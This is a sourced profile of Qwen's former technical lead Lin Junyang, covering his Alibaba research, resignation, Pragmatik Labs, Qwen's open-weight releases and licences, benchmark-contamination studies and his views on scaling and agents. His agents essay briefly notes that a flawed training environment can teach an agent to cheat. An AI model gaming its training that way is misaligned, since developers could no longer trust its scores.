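# Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) on open-weight Qwen models, scaling and the path to AGI

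## Lin Junyang's career, from Alibaba research to Pragmatik Labs

Lin Junyang, who also goes by Justin Lin, is a Chinese AI researcher. Until March 2026 he was the technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. He now runs Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up that works on AI agents.

Qwen consists mainly of language models. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest training stage, where it learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. An agent works on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Much post-training now relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and is adjusted towards those that score well. Alibaba has released most Qwen models with open weights,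 so anyone can download and run the trained parameters, but it usually doesn't release the training data. The company and most of the press call this "open source".

Lin's opinions get attention largely because the Qwen models are so widely used. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reported over a billion Qwen downloads and more than 200,000 derived models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, called Lin key to the team's open-weight releases from 2024 onwards. Accounts differ on how much of this was Lin's decision, so Qwen's releases show what Alibaba chose to do and are only indirect evidence of what he wanted. Insiders told Caixin that Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and Lin's superior, defined the open-source strategy. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of a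 report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, says former members of the model team gave more of the credit to Lin and to an earlier technical head, Zhou Chang.

### Linguistics, M6 and OFA

Lin earned a bachelor's degree in English and then a master's in linguistics at Peking University, where he moved towards computational work. In 2019 he joined the Damo Academy, Alibaba's research institute, and worked on language processing for search and recommendation.

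His best-known early project was M6, a model for both images and Chinese text. For *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) assembled 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text, about 112 billion tokens, and trained versions with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. Three of the paper's 25 authors, including Lin, were joint first authors. The larger version ran on 128 Nvidia A100 chips and used a mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small gating network sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation each token receives. The 100-billion-parameter model had the same depth and width as the team's 327-million-parameter base model, but 1,024 experts where the base model had one. It came close to the prediction score of the 10-billion-parameter model, which had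 no such experts, in about half the training time.

Seven months later, the team increased the model's size by another factor of a hundred. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia V100 chips in about ten days. Memory was the obstacle, so they trained the model in two stages. In the first, all the layers shared one set of weights, so a 36-layer model had to store only a thirty-sixth of its layer weights. In the second, the team copied the shared weights into every layer and let each layer's weights change independently. On a 1.4-billion-parameter test model, the shared version processed 248 training samples a second, against 48 for the ordinary version. For the 10-trillion-parameter model, the team also moved parameters to the computers' ordinary memory, which is slower.

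Fitting a model with ten trillion parameters on limited hardware was impressive, but there is less evidence that the model performed well. The team reported that it predicted text better than M6-T, a predecessor about a tenth of its size.

*OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), short for "One For All", introduced a smaller model that could caption images, answer questions about them, locate objects, generate pictures and handle plain text. Lin was fourth of ten authors. The model represented text, image fragments and the coordinates of boxes around objects as sequences of tokens from one vocabulary. Its five versions had between 33 million and 930 million parameters. The team trained them on 20 million publicly available image-text pairs, compared with 1.8 billion for a rival system, SimVLM. On a standard test of questions about images, the largest version scored 82.0 and SimVLM scored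 80.3. The team published the code and the models.

These papers show that before Qwen, Lin was working on very large models, models that take in more than text, and ways to build both with a modest number of chips. They are group papers from a company laboratory, so they can't establish what he himself believed.

### Leading Qwen

Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) dates Lin's appointment as head of the Qwen project to 2022, when Alibaba merged Damo's language and vision teams into a new unit, Tongyi Lab, under Zhou Jingren. Cheng also writes that Lin took over in 2022, after Zhou Chang departed, but Caixin reports that Zhou Chang left Alibaba only in 2024. Zhou Chang may have given up the role well before he left the company. Alibaba Cloud launched the first Qwen models, under the name Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023.

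Qwen began as a side project while Alibaba's main model was closed, and then overtook that model, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026). In 2025, at 32, Lin became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks. Qwen's core team stayed small, with slightly more than 100 people by Cheng's account, while the model-training group at its rival ByteDance reportedly had close to 2,000.

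Lin kept expanding this team's work. It added image generation and speech, and from mid-2025 it built its own infrastructure group instead of depending on Alibaba Cloud's. That October he disclosed that he had also set up a robotics team inside Qwen, according to *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西. Several of these efforts duplicated work other teams in Tongyi Lab were already doing.

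Alibaba funded this work to attract cloud customers and build a mass-market AI app. Free models bring developers to Alibaba Cloud, and some of the organisations that adopt them later buy its services. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), which translates reports by the Chinese outlets 36Kr and LatePost, describes Alibaba as treating technical reputation and open source as means to those two ends. This arrangement suited Lin's team as long as downloads counted as success.

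### The departure from Alibaba

On 2 March 2026 the Qwen team released a set of small models. Just after midnight on 4 March, Beijing time, Lin wrote on X that he was stepping down and said goodbye to his "beloved qwen". He gave no explanation, and neither he nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from Reuters (Che and Chen, *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns*). Alibaba confirmed his departure in a letter to staff the next day, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chiefs exit*. Chief executive Eddie Wu approved the resignation. Yu Bowen, who led Qwen's post-training, left at the same time. Hui Binyuan, who led its coding models, had gone to Meta in January.

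That much is on record, but the reasons come from press reports, which mostly cite unnamed sources. Many of these reports rely on the same LatePost and 36Kr stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be.

The best-supported explanation for Lin's resignation is a reorganisation. His team handled pretraining, post-training and infrastructure together, across text, images and code. Tongyi Lab planned to split it by function and merge the pieces with other teams, which would have reduced what Lin managed. The plan also conflicted with his view, which he had argued for a year, that people working on different training stages should be more closely integrated. Caixin likewise reported that he wanted to join pretraining and post-training, which companies such as Meta separate. In the same period, Zhou Jingren recruited Zhou Hao, a researcher from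 Google DeepMind, to take over post-training and report directly to him. Management discussed the restructuring with employees at an emergency meeting on 4 March, so there is little doubt that it was real, but its role in Lin's resignation is still only a reasonable inference.

Employees at that meeting also asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen's own researchers were short of both computing power and new hires. Zhou Jingren conceded that the team had long worked under tight limits and attributed the difference to historical factors. Wu apologised for poor communication about the constraints, according to Recode China AI.

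The evidence on commercial pressure is more mixed. Wu's management probably wanted more revenue from Qwen, but none of the evidence ties Lin's decision to a particular commercial demand. LatePost's sources, in Geopolitechs' translation, said that some at Alibaba worried that free models cut into sales of paid access, and that some executives considered Qwen3.5, the flagship of February 2026, a "half-finished product". ByteDance, with closed models, was competing hard for cloud customers. Alibaba had also spent heavily to promote the Qwen app over the Lunar New Year. Che and Chen cited figures showing the app's monthly users rising from 31 million in January to 203 million in February, but LatePost judged that the campaign had done little to close the gap with ByteDance's app, Doubao.

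36Kr confirmed that Lin himself submitted a resignation on 3 March, and LatePost's sources said it surprised the company. But one Qwen colleague replied to the news that leaving had not been Lin's choice, APPSO reported in *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026). The two accounts are compatible. APPSO reported that Lin walked out of an internal meeting that day over strategy and organisation and resigned within hours. Someone whose job is about to shrink can resign freely while his colleagues see him as forced out.

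Alibaba executives told the 4 March meeting that the changes were an expansion of Qwen, would bring in more people and resources, and had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, admitted that the company had communicated them badly. Asked whether Lin might return, human resources said the company would put nobody on a pedestal and would not keep people at any cost, Recode China AI reported. The staff letter of 5 March set up a task force on foundation models, the large general models on which Alibaba builds its products, under Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), Wu also promised to spend more on AI research and to keep the open-source strategy. The Next Web reported in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* (2026) that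 by August the company had wavered on open weights and then moved back towards them, while trying to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

### Pragmatik Labs

For a few months Lin worked alone. He called himself an independent researcher on his website and said he cared about how to get from models that produce convincing output to systems that can reason, act and improve through contact with the world. He developed this idea in an essay on agents, and it became his company's programme.

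On 11 August 2026 Lin announced Pragmatik Labs on X, saying it would research "next-generation agents across digital and physical worlds". The digital agents are for office work, business operations and industrial workflows, and the physical ones are meant to adapt and act in real environments. Lin had not said what form the physical agents would take, though the term usually means robots. The company's website also describes long-running tasks and putting research into use so that feedback can guide the next round, and its recruiting text mentions superintelligence. The company launched without a model, product or demonstration.

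The name Pragmatik goes back to Lin's first subject, linguistics. A friend had recommended pragmatics to him, the branch that studies meaning in context, and Lin wrote that the name "just means being back to where it happens". He added a second sense, pragmaticism, which he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should aim for. APPSO took this to mean that AGI should ultimately solve real problems and create value. That aim gives researchers little specific guidance, but it fits a company that wants to learn from what its agents manage to do.

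The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) led the first investment round. Tencent and the Shanghai Future Industries Fund also invested, and Lin thanked the fund in his post. The Next Web identified it as a 10-billion-yuan fund (about $1.4 billion) with a 15-year horizon, financed entirely by the city government. The fund's stake, whose size has not been disclosed, makes a public body one of the company's owners. 老编聊科技 (2026), in *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs*, relayed reports of $100 million each from Gaorong and HSG and $20 million from Tencent.

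Reports of the company's valuation also rely on unnamed sources. Osawa first reported the $2 billion figure for The Information in May, in *Former Alibaba Star Researcher Starts New AI Lab, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation*, and later coverage applied it to the round that Lin announced in August. On 20 November Bloomberg reported a second round at $5 billion, with the carmaker Geely and the investment firms HyT Capital and CDH Investments as new backers, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026). Pragmatik and the new investors had not answered requests for comment when 凤凰网 published *林俊旸AI公司完成新融资* (2026) the same day. The second round raised only tens of millions of dollars, which bought less than 2 percent of the company, so the $5 billion valuation reflects what a few investors would pay for a very small share.

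## His case for open weights and Qwen's release record

In January 2026, two months before he left Alibaba, Lin explained why Qwen gives its models away. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes an abridged translation. Lin said much of this practice had come about through chance and circumstance, then described requests people had made to the team. He offered little theory.

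### Students, phone makers and missing languages

The small models began as test models. In 2023 the team lacked the computing power to run every experiment on a 7B model (7 billion parameters), so it tested ideas on a 1.8B model first. A junior colleague suggested releasing that one too. Lin didn't see the point, since a model of that size was almost unusable at the time. The colleague answered that many master's and doctoral students couldn't afford to experiment on 7B, and that a 1.8B model would let them graduate on time. Phone manufacturers then told the team that 7B was too big for them and 1.8B too small, so it made models of 3B to 4B.

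The Qwen team had assumed that supporting Chinese and English was enough until Lin asked some Korean developers why they hadn't used Qwen for a model of their own. They told him it understood no Korean. He said that hurt, and the fix turned out to be simple. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. In *The Future of Qwen*, Lin (2025) told developers that Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in Qwen2.5. Qwen's release notes list 201 for Qwen3.5. African languages were still missing in January 2026 because the data was hard to collect. Lin sounded more idealistic on this subject than elsewhere, saying that if the goal isn't to help all of humanity, it might be better not to do the work at all.

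His last example was a fault in Qwen's image-editing model. When users removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. Outside developers noticed this, and Lin said the team would never have thought of it. Fixing it became the main aim of the next version.

Lin made the same argument more briefly in the 2025 talk. "We love open sourcing", he said, because developers' feedback improves the models and contact with developers encourages the team. He added that every model size has users, even 0.6B, and that the team publishes compressed versions for weaker hardware.

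Lin was promoting Alibaba's products on both occasions, and he described some of the events more than two years after they happened. The 1.8B story is still fairly credible, because in it Lin argues against the release and turns out to be wrong.

### Zhou Jingren's business case

Zhou Jingren, Lin's superior, gave Alibaba's reasons to the Chinese outlet LatePost when Qwen3 came out in April 2025. Pandaily's translation of the interview, *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, calls Zhou the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models.

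Zhou expects AI models to become a basic input for business, and thinks open release spreads them faster. A company can try a free model in its own operations without hesitation. Its engineers and outside researchers then help improve the technology. Zhou also regards models as inseparable from the cloud services Alibaba sells.

He also argued that staying closed is the bigger risk, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster, as happened with Android and the data-processing system Spark. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, was less confident. At AGI-Next, he warned that China's gap with the United States might be widening, since most American models are closed and China's success with open ones can create a flattering impression.

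Zhou's reasons and Lin's both support releasing the weights of small and medium models. Zhou matched sizes to customers (4B for phones, 8B for personal computers and cars, 32B for companies), and a student can download the same files. But students can't run the largest models, so Lin's stories give Alibaba little reason to open them. Companies will pay for those models, which by Zhou's reasoning gives Alibaba a motive to keep them closed.

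### What Qwen released

Lin dates the start of Qwen's open releases to 3 August 2023. Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 followed in February and June 2024. The table lists the other main generations up to Lin's departure, then the specialised lines. Lin (2025) presented several of the specialised lines in *Keynote Talk 2* at a workshop on open science. In names such as 30B-A3B, the second figure is the number of parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token.

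| Series | Released | Open models | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | From August 2023 | 1.8B, 7B and others | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Several sizes up to 72B | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Six from 0.6B to 32B; 30B-A3B; 235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | February to March 2026 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B; 35B-A3B; 122B-A10B; 397B-A17B | Apache 2.0 |
| Vision | 2024–2025 | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
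| Audio and speech | 2024–2026 | Qwen2-Audio, the Omni models, Qwen3-TTS | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Code | 2024–2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3-Coder | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Images | 2025 | Models that generate and edit pictures | Mostly Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell a model released under it, on conditions such as keeping the licence text and notices. Lin told developers they could put such a model into their business without asking Alibaba.

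Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, an older licence for some of the models, is a little stricter. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users must request a separate licence, and anyone who passes the model on must include an attribution notice. The user limit mainly affects other large technology companies, since hardly any student or start-up would reach it.

Neither licence provides access to the training data. Lin said that Qwen's code repository held little besides scripts. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a report on the flagship of August 2026, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore run a Qwen model and train it further, but they can't rebuild it or see what data it was trained on.

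### The closed flagships

While Lin was in charge, Alibaba also withheld the weights of its largest models, the Max line. In the talk in which he said he loved open sourcing, Lin also said Qwen2.5-Max matched the leading American models of the time, but customers could use it only through Alibaba's services. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* lists four more closed releases between September 2025 and July 2026, beginning with Qwen3-Max-Preview.

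The boundary was less clear with Qwen3.5, where customers paid for a service built around a model they could also download. Willison quotes Lin's explanation that the paid Qwen3.5-Plus was a hosted version of the open 397B model. It could take in a million tokens at once, compared with the open version's native 256,000, and it came with search and a tool for running code.

Since Lin left, Alibaba has twice changed course on whether to open its largest models. In April 2026 it opened two medium-sized Qwen3.6 models but kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed, followed by Qwen3.7-Max in May. In July it announced that it would open Qwen3.8-Max. Willison relayed the analyst Ben Thompson's theory that a recent speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source might have influenced the decision.

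Qwen released the weights on 12 August, the first time anyone could download a Max-class model. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version handles only text and always reasons at length before it answers, while the paid, hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images and can answer directly.

It also came with a new kind of licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, a business that sells access to models or an AI assistant for work needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. The 27B model released two days later had no such condition.

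Later in August the team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125B model that previews the Qwen4 design, under the Qwen Community License. The terms are tighter in one respect, because companies selling model access or assistants for coding and office work need permission whatever their revenue. Other commercial products must display the model's name once they pass 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Internal use remains free. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that such terms raise a question in Europe, where the AI Act treats models under free and open licences more leniently.

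In November Alibaba kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with earlier flagships. Alibaba had opened the 235B flagship of Qwen3 and the 397B flagship of Qwen3.5, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model it had opened. On 4 December the company released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The model accepts text, images and video, with a context of more than a million tokens. In compressed form it runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026).

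Nine months after Lin's departure, Alibaba still releases the weights of models that an individual can run and usually sells access to its best one. This continuity gives some support to the insiders who credited Zhou with the strategy, because it would be harder to explain if open release had depended on Lin. The stricter licences appeared only after he left, but by then Alibaba was also trying to earn more from Qwen, and the record doesn't show whether Lin would have opposed them.

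### How widely developers use Qwen

In a count published in August 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms. Fortune (2026) describes these as downloads from the past six months, while China Daily treats them as the all-time total. China Daily's reading is more plausible, because Caixin had reported just over a billion early in the year, and Hugging Face's two billion would bring that to about three.

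Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files. Automated software tests and repeated fetches inflate the number, especially for small models, whereas a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

Small models also account for most of Qwen's lead, and Lin's junior colleague had judged the demand for them better than Lin had. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 8B parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined.

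Derivatives, which are models others make by adapting an existing one, are better evidence that developers build on Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them in August and reported growth of 180 to 210 a day, as quoted by Constellation Research. Lambert and Brand, who exclude repackaged copies and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

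Qwen is less dominant when people use open models through a hosted service. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, DeepSeek handled 31.1 percent of open-model traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2 percent. These figures count only each month's ten most-used models, so they probably understate Qwen, whose use is spread over many sizes. Even so, Qwen seems to lead mainly as a starting point for other people's work, which is close to what the students and phone makers had asked for.

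### A default model for research on reasoning

Academic work on reasoning depends on such starting points. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, and a program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one. This takes many attempts, so a laboratory with few chips wants a small model that is already good at maths. Qwen2.5 was free and strong in that subject. Pandaily mentions that Fei-Fei Li's team trained a reasoning model from Qwen very cheaply, and that DeepSeek used Qwen for some of the smaller versions of its R1 model. Lin encouraged this kind of use, and in 2025 he recommended the 32B version of Qwen3 for reinforcement learning.

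In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Qwen models trained with random rewards still improved on maths tests. A random reward carries no information about which solutions are right, so the models can't have learned any mathematics from it. Almost any such training may bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining, or the tests may have been measuring something besides reasoning.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence for the second explanation. They noticed that the strange gains came mostly from Qwen2.5 on well-known tests such as MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and rarely appeared in other models such as Meta's Llama. So they cut the ends off test questions and had Qwen2.5 supply the missing text. Because a question can usually continue in many sensible ways, a model that reproduces the original ending has probably seen it before. They concluded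 that Qwen2.5 had been exposed to widely used tests in the huge amounts of web text used to pretrain it. This benchmark contamination makes conclusions drawn from those scores unreliable.

If the models were partly remembering, the effect of random rewards should vanish on questions nobody had published. To check this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. On these problems, accurate rewards steadily improved performance beyond what the original model could do, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

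This is good evidence that memory explains much of the puzzle, though arithmetic is a narrow substitute for competition mathematics, and the experiment can't show how much of a particular Qwen score comes from recall. It also doesn't imply that Alibaba deliberately trained on the tests, since popular questions are all over the web. The result is rather encouraging for reinforcement learning, because correct rewards still helped on problems the model could not have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later examined the mechanism and describes the training as activating "memorization shortcuts" already in the model.

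The finding also affects a result Lin liked to cite. In the 2025 talk, he said reinforcement learning had raised a 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 65 to 80. That model, QwQ-32B, was based on Qwen2.5, and AIME is among the tests in question. The improvement may well be real, but confirming its size would require newer questions.

Researchers could run these checks only because Alibaba had released the weights. When a model is available only through a paid service, the company controls how it is trained, so outsiders could not have tested the effect of random rewards. But Alibaba did not release the training data, so Wu and colleagues could not search it for the test questions and had to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Qwen's popularity made the error more serious, because researchers could mistake a peculiarity of one model family for a general fact about reinforcement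 learning until someone repeated the experiment on Llama.

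## His views on scaling and AGI and the team's experiments

Lin gave his fullest account of where AI is heading in early 2026. He gave a talk at AGI-Next in January, then joined a panel with Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He published an essay on agents in March, about three weeks after leaving Alibaba. The panel was in Chinese. ChinaTalk's English version cuts the discussion by about half, while Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) keeps more of Lin's answers but condenses his wording.

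### Linear progress, self-learning and rare problems

The moderator asked whether better memory would bring a leap in AI during 2026. Lin answered that technology develops linearly, but people experience it intensely. Even ChatGPT had looked like linear growth to those building large models. A small improvement in coding ability can create a lot of economic value, he said, so outsiders think AI is advancing quickly while its developers are still fixing embarrassing bugs. He expected the same with memory. Current systems could recall past events, but this didn't make them seem very smart. Memory might become good enough to feel human, and people would call that a breakthrough, but he thought it was at least a year away.

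This claim is hard to test because Lin didn't say what he was measuring. If an agent's success rate on each step rises steadily from 90 to 99 percent, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing a twenty-step task rises from about 12 to 82 percent. A developer measuring single steps and a customer measuring whole tasks would describe the same progress very differently.

Lin saw plenty of room for further scaling. On the panel, he said reinforcement learning was still at an early stage because nobody had fully scaled its computing power, and infrastructure problems were holding it back worldwide. In the 2025 talk, he had also defended pretraining, presenting this as a disagreement with others in the field. His team still had good data it hadn't used and other data it hadn't cleaned properly. He also suggested using reinforcement learning during pretraining.

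He agreed with the other panellists that the next step would be self-learning, in which models improve through their own work. He said ordinary conversation doesn't achieve this because it only makes the context longer, and the model often gets duller. He wondered whether a model could get stronger by producing more tokens, much as a person can do something very difficult by working for 30 hours, according to the rough translation in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). He also wanted agents that act without the human instructions that models need today. In future, the environment might prompt a model and the model would decide for itself what to do, which he recognised as a safety risk.

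Lin thinks automated AI researchers might not need much self-learning, because training a model could become a standardised process. An experiment at Alibaba later that year fits this idea. Alibaba (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-Max spent a month designing data pipelines, running experiments and diagnosing errors in fully automated runs. After 33 cycles, its score on a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis had risen from 40 to 45. The figures come from a press release, but they suggest that a model can now do a lot of routine training work. They are weak evidence on whether progress is linear. Testing that would require a series of such runs, each starting from the improved model.

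Lin thought agents would have to interact with the physical world to do longer tasks. He gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which hasn't transformed drug development because people must still run physical experiments to get feedback. He imagined AI directing laboratory robots, with the most interesting developments coming over the next three to five years. In Geopolitechs's translation, he added that tasks confined to screens "may be solved this year", but in ChinaTalk's he said only that some of this could happen quite quickly. Both translations are loose, so it would be unfair to hold him to the first, much bolder forecast.

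Lin's idea of what AGI is for came from his years in search and recommendation. It is easy to recommend what is already popular. Lin had tried to promote rarely chosen items instead, which he compared to sprinting down a dead end. General agents might finally succeed with the rare cases. Lin thought AI's greatest charm was that it could solve a problem for someone who had looked everywhere for help and found nobody who could. Ordinary benchmarks test this poorly because most of their questions have answers that somebody already knows. He admitted that the field had no common measure of AI's usefulness in daily life, as recommendation systems have with click rates.

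### Agentic thinking

Lin turned these hopes into a programme in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. He starts with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning worked for them because a program can reliably check answers in maths and code, so training rewards correct answers over plausible ones. These models reason alone and then answer. Lin expects agentic thinking to become dominant instead, which he describes as "thinking in order to act", with plans that change as the environment responds.

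An agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act. It must also choose its tools, cope with incomplete information, revise its plan when something fails, and keep track of what it is doing over many steps.

This also makes training harder. Lin gives the example of a coding agent that has to run its programs against live tests. While the tests run, the machines that generate the model's attempts sit idle, and the machines that update it run short of finished attempts to train on. He therefore wants laboratories to separate the two systems more cleanly. He also wants researchers to care as much about the quality of training environments as they once did about the diversity of data, partly because a flawed environment can teach an agent to cheat.

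Lin thinks agentic thinking may eventually replace much of the long, isolated reasoning that current models produce. The essay contains no experiment to support this, and Qwen's results show that long reasoning can help a lot. In the 2025 talk, he reported that Qwen3 scored just over 40 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with a very small thinking budget (the maximum number of tokens it may use for reasoning) and more than 80 with a budget of 32,000 tokens. His narrower criticism still seems right, since a model that reasons at length about every request wastes compute on the easy ones. Supporting the stronger prediction would require comparing tool use with longer reasoning when both use the same amount of compute.

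### Computing power and a missed chance with chips

Lin estimated that the United States might have roughly ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, but gave no source for the figure. He was at least as concerned about how companies used their computing power. He said OpenAI and others put huge amounts into research on the next generation of models, while Qwen spent most of its own on meeting delivery commitments. Zhou Jingren's admission at the March staff meeting supports this part of his account.

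He saw some advantage in having few chips. Rich labs sometimes waste chips on failed training runs, he said, whereas poor ones have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together. His work on M6 was an early example of this joint design. But labs also discover new methods through failed runs, and a shortage of chips is probably better at making known methods more efficient than at producing new ones.

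Lin hoped the next step would be to design a model and a chip together, which he had missed a chance to do in 2021. Alibaba's chip team needed three years to bring out a chip, so it asked him whether models would still be multimodal by then and still use the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Neither side understood the other's technical explanations, and nothing came of it. By January 2026 models were still multimodal and still used the Transformer, and Lin wished he had pushed harder.

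Alibaba has since moved in the direction he wanted. Eddie Wu told analysts on 19 November 2026 that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its semiconductor subsidiary, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Other accounts of the call agree, but they all rely on Wu's statement, and he didn't say how much of the training would run on these chips. 凤凰网 treated the news as a turning point, because Chinese companies had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run them. Wu expected closer coordination between chips and models to lower costs. That is close to Lin's idea, although training a model on a company's own chips doesn't mean the two were designed together.

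The shortage has not ended. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) quoted Wu as saying that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected". But on the same call he cut the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50 percent to between 30 and 45 percent. He also said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which it had presented only two months earlier. 凤凰网 blamed limited computing power. T-Head plans to start mass-producing a chip in early 2027 that is three times as powerful as its current one.

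### China's chances of leading

The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20 percent, and called that very optimistic given America's historical head start. The panel didn't agree, and Lin was asked about the leading company, but Wallstreetcn's summary presents the number as a shared view that China has at most a 20 percent chance of leading the next paradigm.

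Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, thought the probability quite high. Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever someone else has shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But he named serious obstacles, including the machines that print circuits onto chips, weak demand from business customers and a shortage of people willing to take big risks. When the moderator asked which company would most likely lead a new paradigm by 2027, he chose OpenAI. He and Lin saw much the same difficulties, but Yao was more confident that catching up on known methods would be enough.

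Tang Jie warned that Chinese models might be falling further behind America's closed models, and he hoped to make progress through efficiency. He said that more data and computing power still improve models, but the gains may no longer justify spending another one or two billion. He proposed measuring how much intelligence each unit of investment buys, and he was sure that a new paradigm would arrive in 2026. If progress came to depend more on efficiency, China's chip shortage would matter less.

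The events of 2026 have changed these judgments only slightly. Training on domestic chips reduces one of the obstacles that Lin and Yao described, but Wu's lower forecasts show that it remains. The strongest public models at the end of the year are still American. Lin's 20 percent estimate covers 2029 to 2031, so nothing has refuted it, and it still looks sensible. He seemed fairly relaxed about the outcome. When asked whether he feared a widening gap in computing power, he said he was content not to be the best in the world as long as Qwen's models solved real problems.

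### Twelve times more pretraining data

The Qwen team's technical reports show how it acted on the belief that pretraining had room to grow.

| Generation | Released | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2023 | Up to 3 trillion |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 7 trillion for most models |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | About 36 trillion |

More data didn't always help. For Qwen2, the team loosened its quality filter and obtained 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on this larger set did not clearly beat one trained on 7 trillion. The team used the larger set only for the smallest model. For Qwen3, it found better material by having a vision model read text out of PDF documents and having specialised Qwen models write synthetic textbooks, questions and code. Training began with 30 trillion tokens of general data, continued with about 5 trillion more that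 concentrated on science, code and reasoning, and ended with a stage that taught the model to handle long documents.

The experience with Qwen2 supports Lin's remark about badly cleaned data. The growth in training data from 3 to 36 trillion tokens is weaker evidence for scaling itself, because the team changed the models' design and post-training at the same time. Alibaba still plans to build larger models. In September 2026, it announced that Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters.

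### Hybrid thinking and the return to separate models

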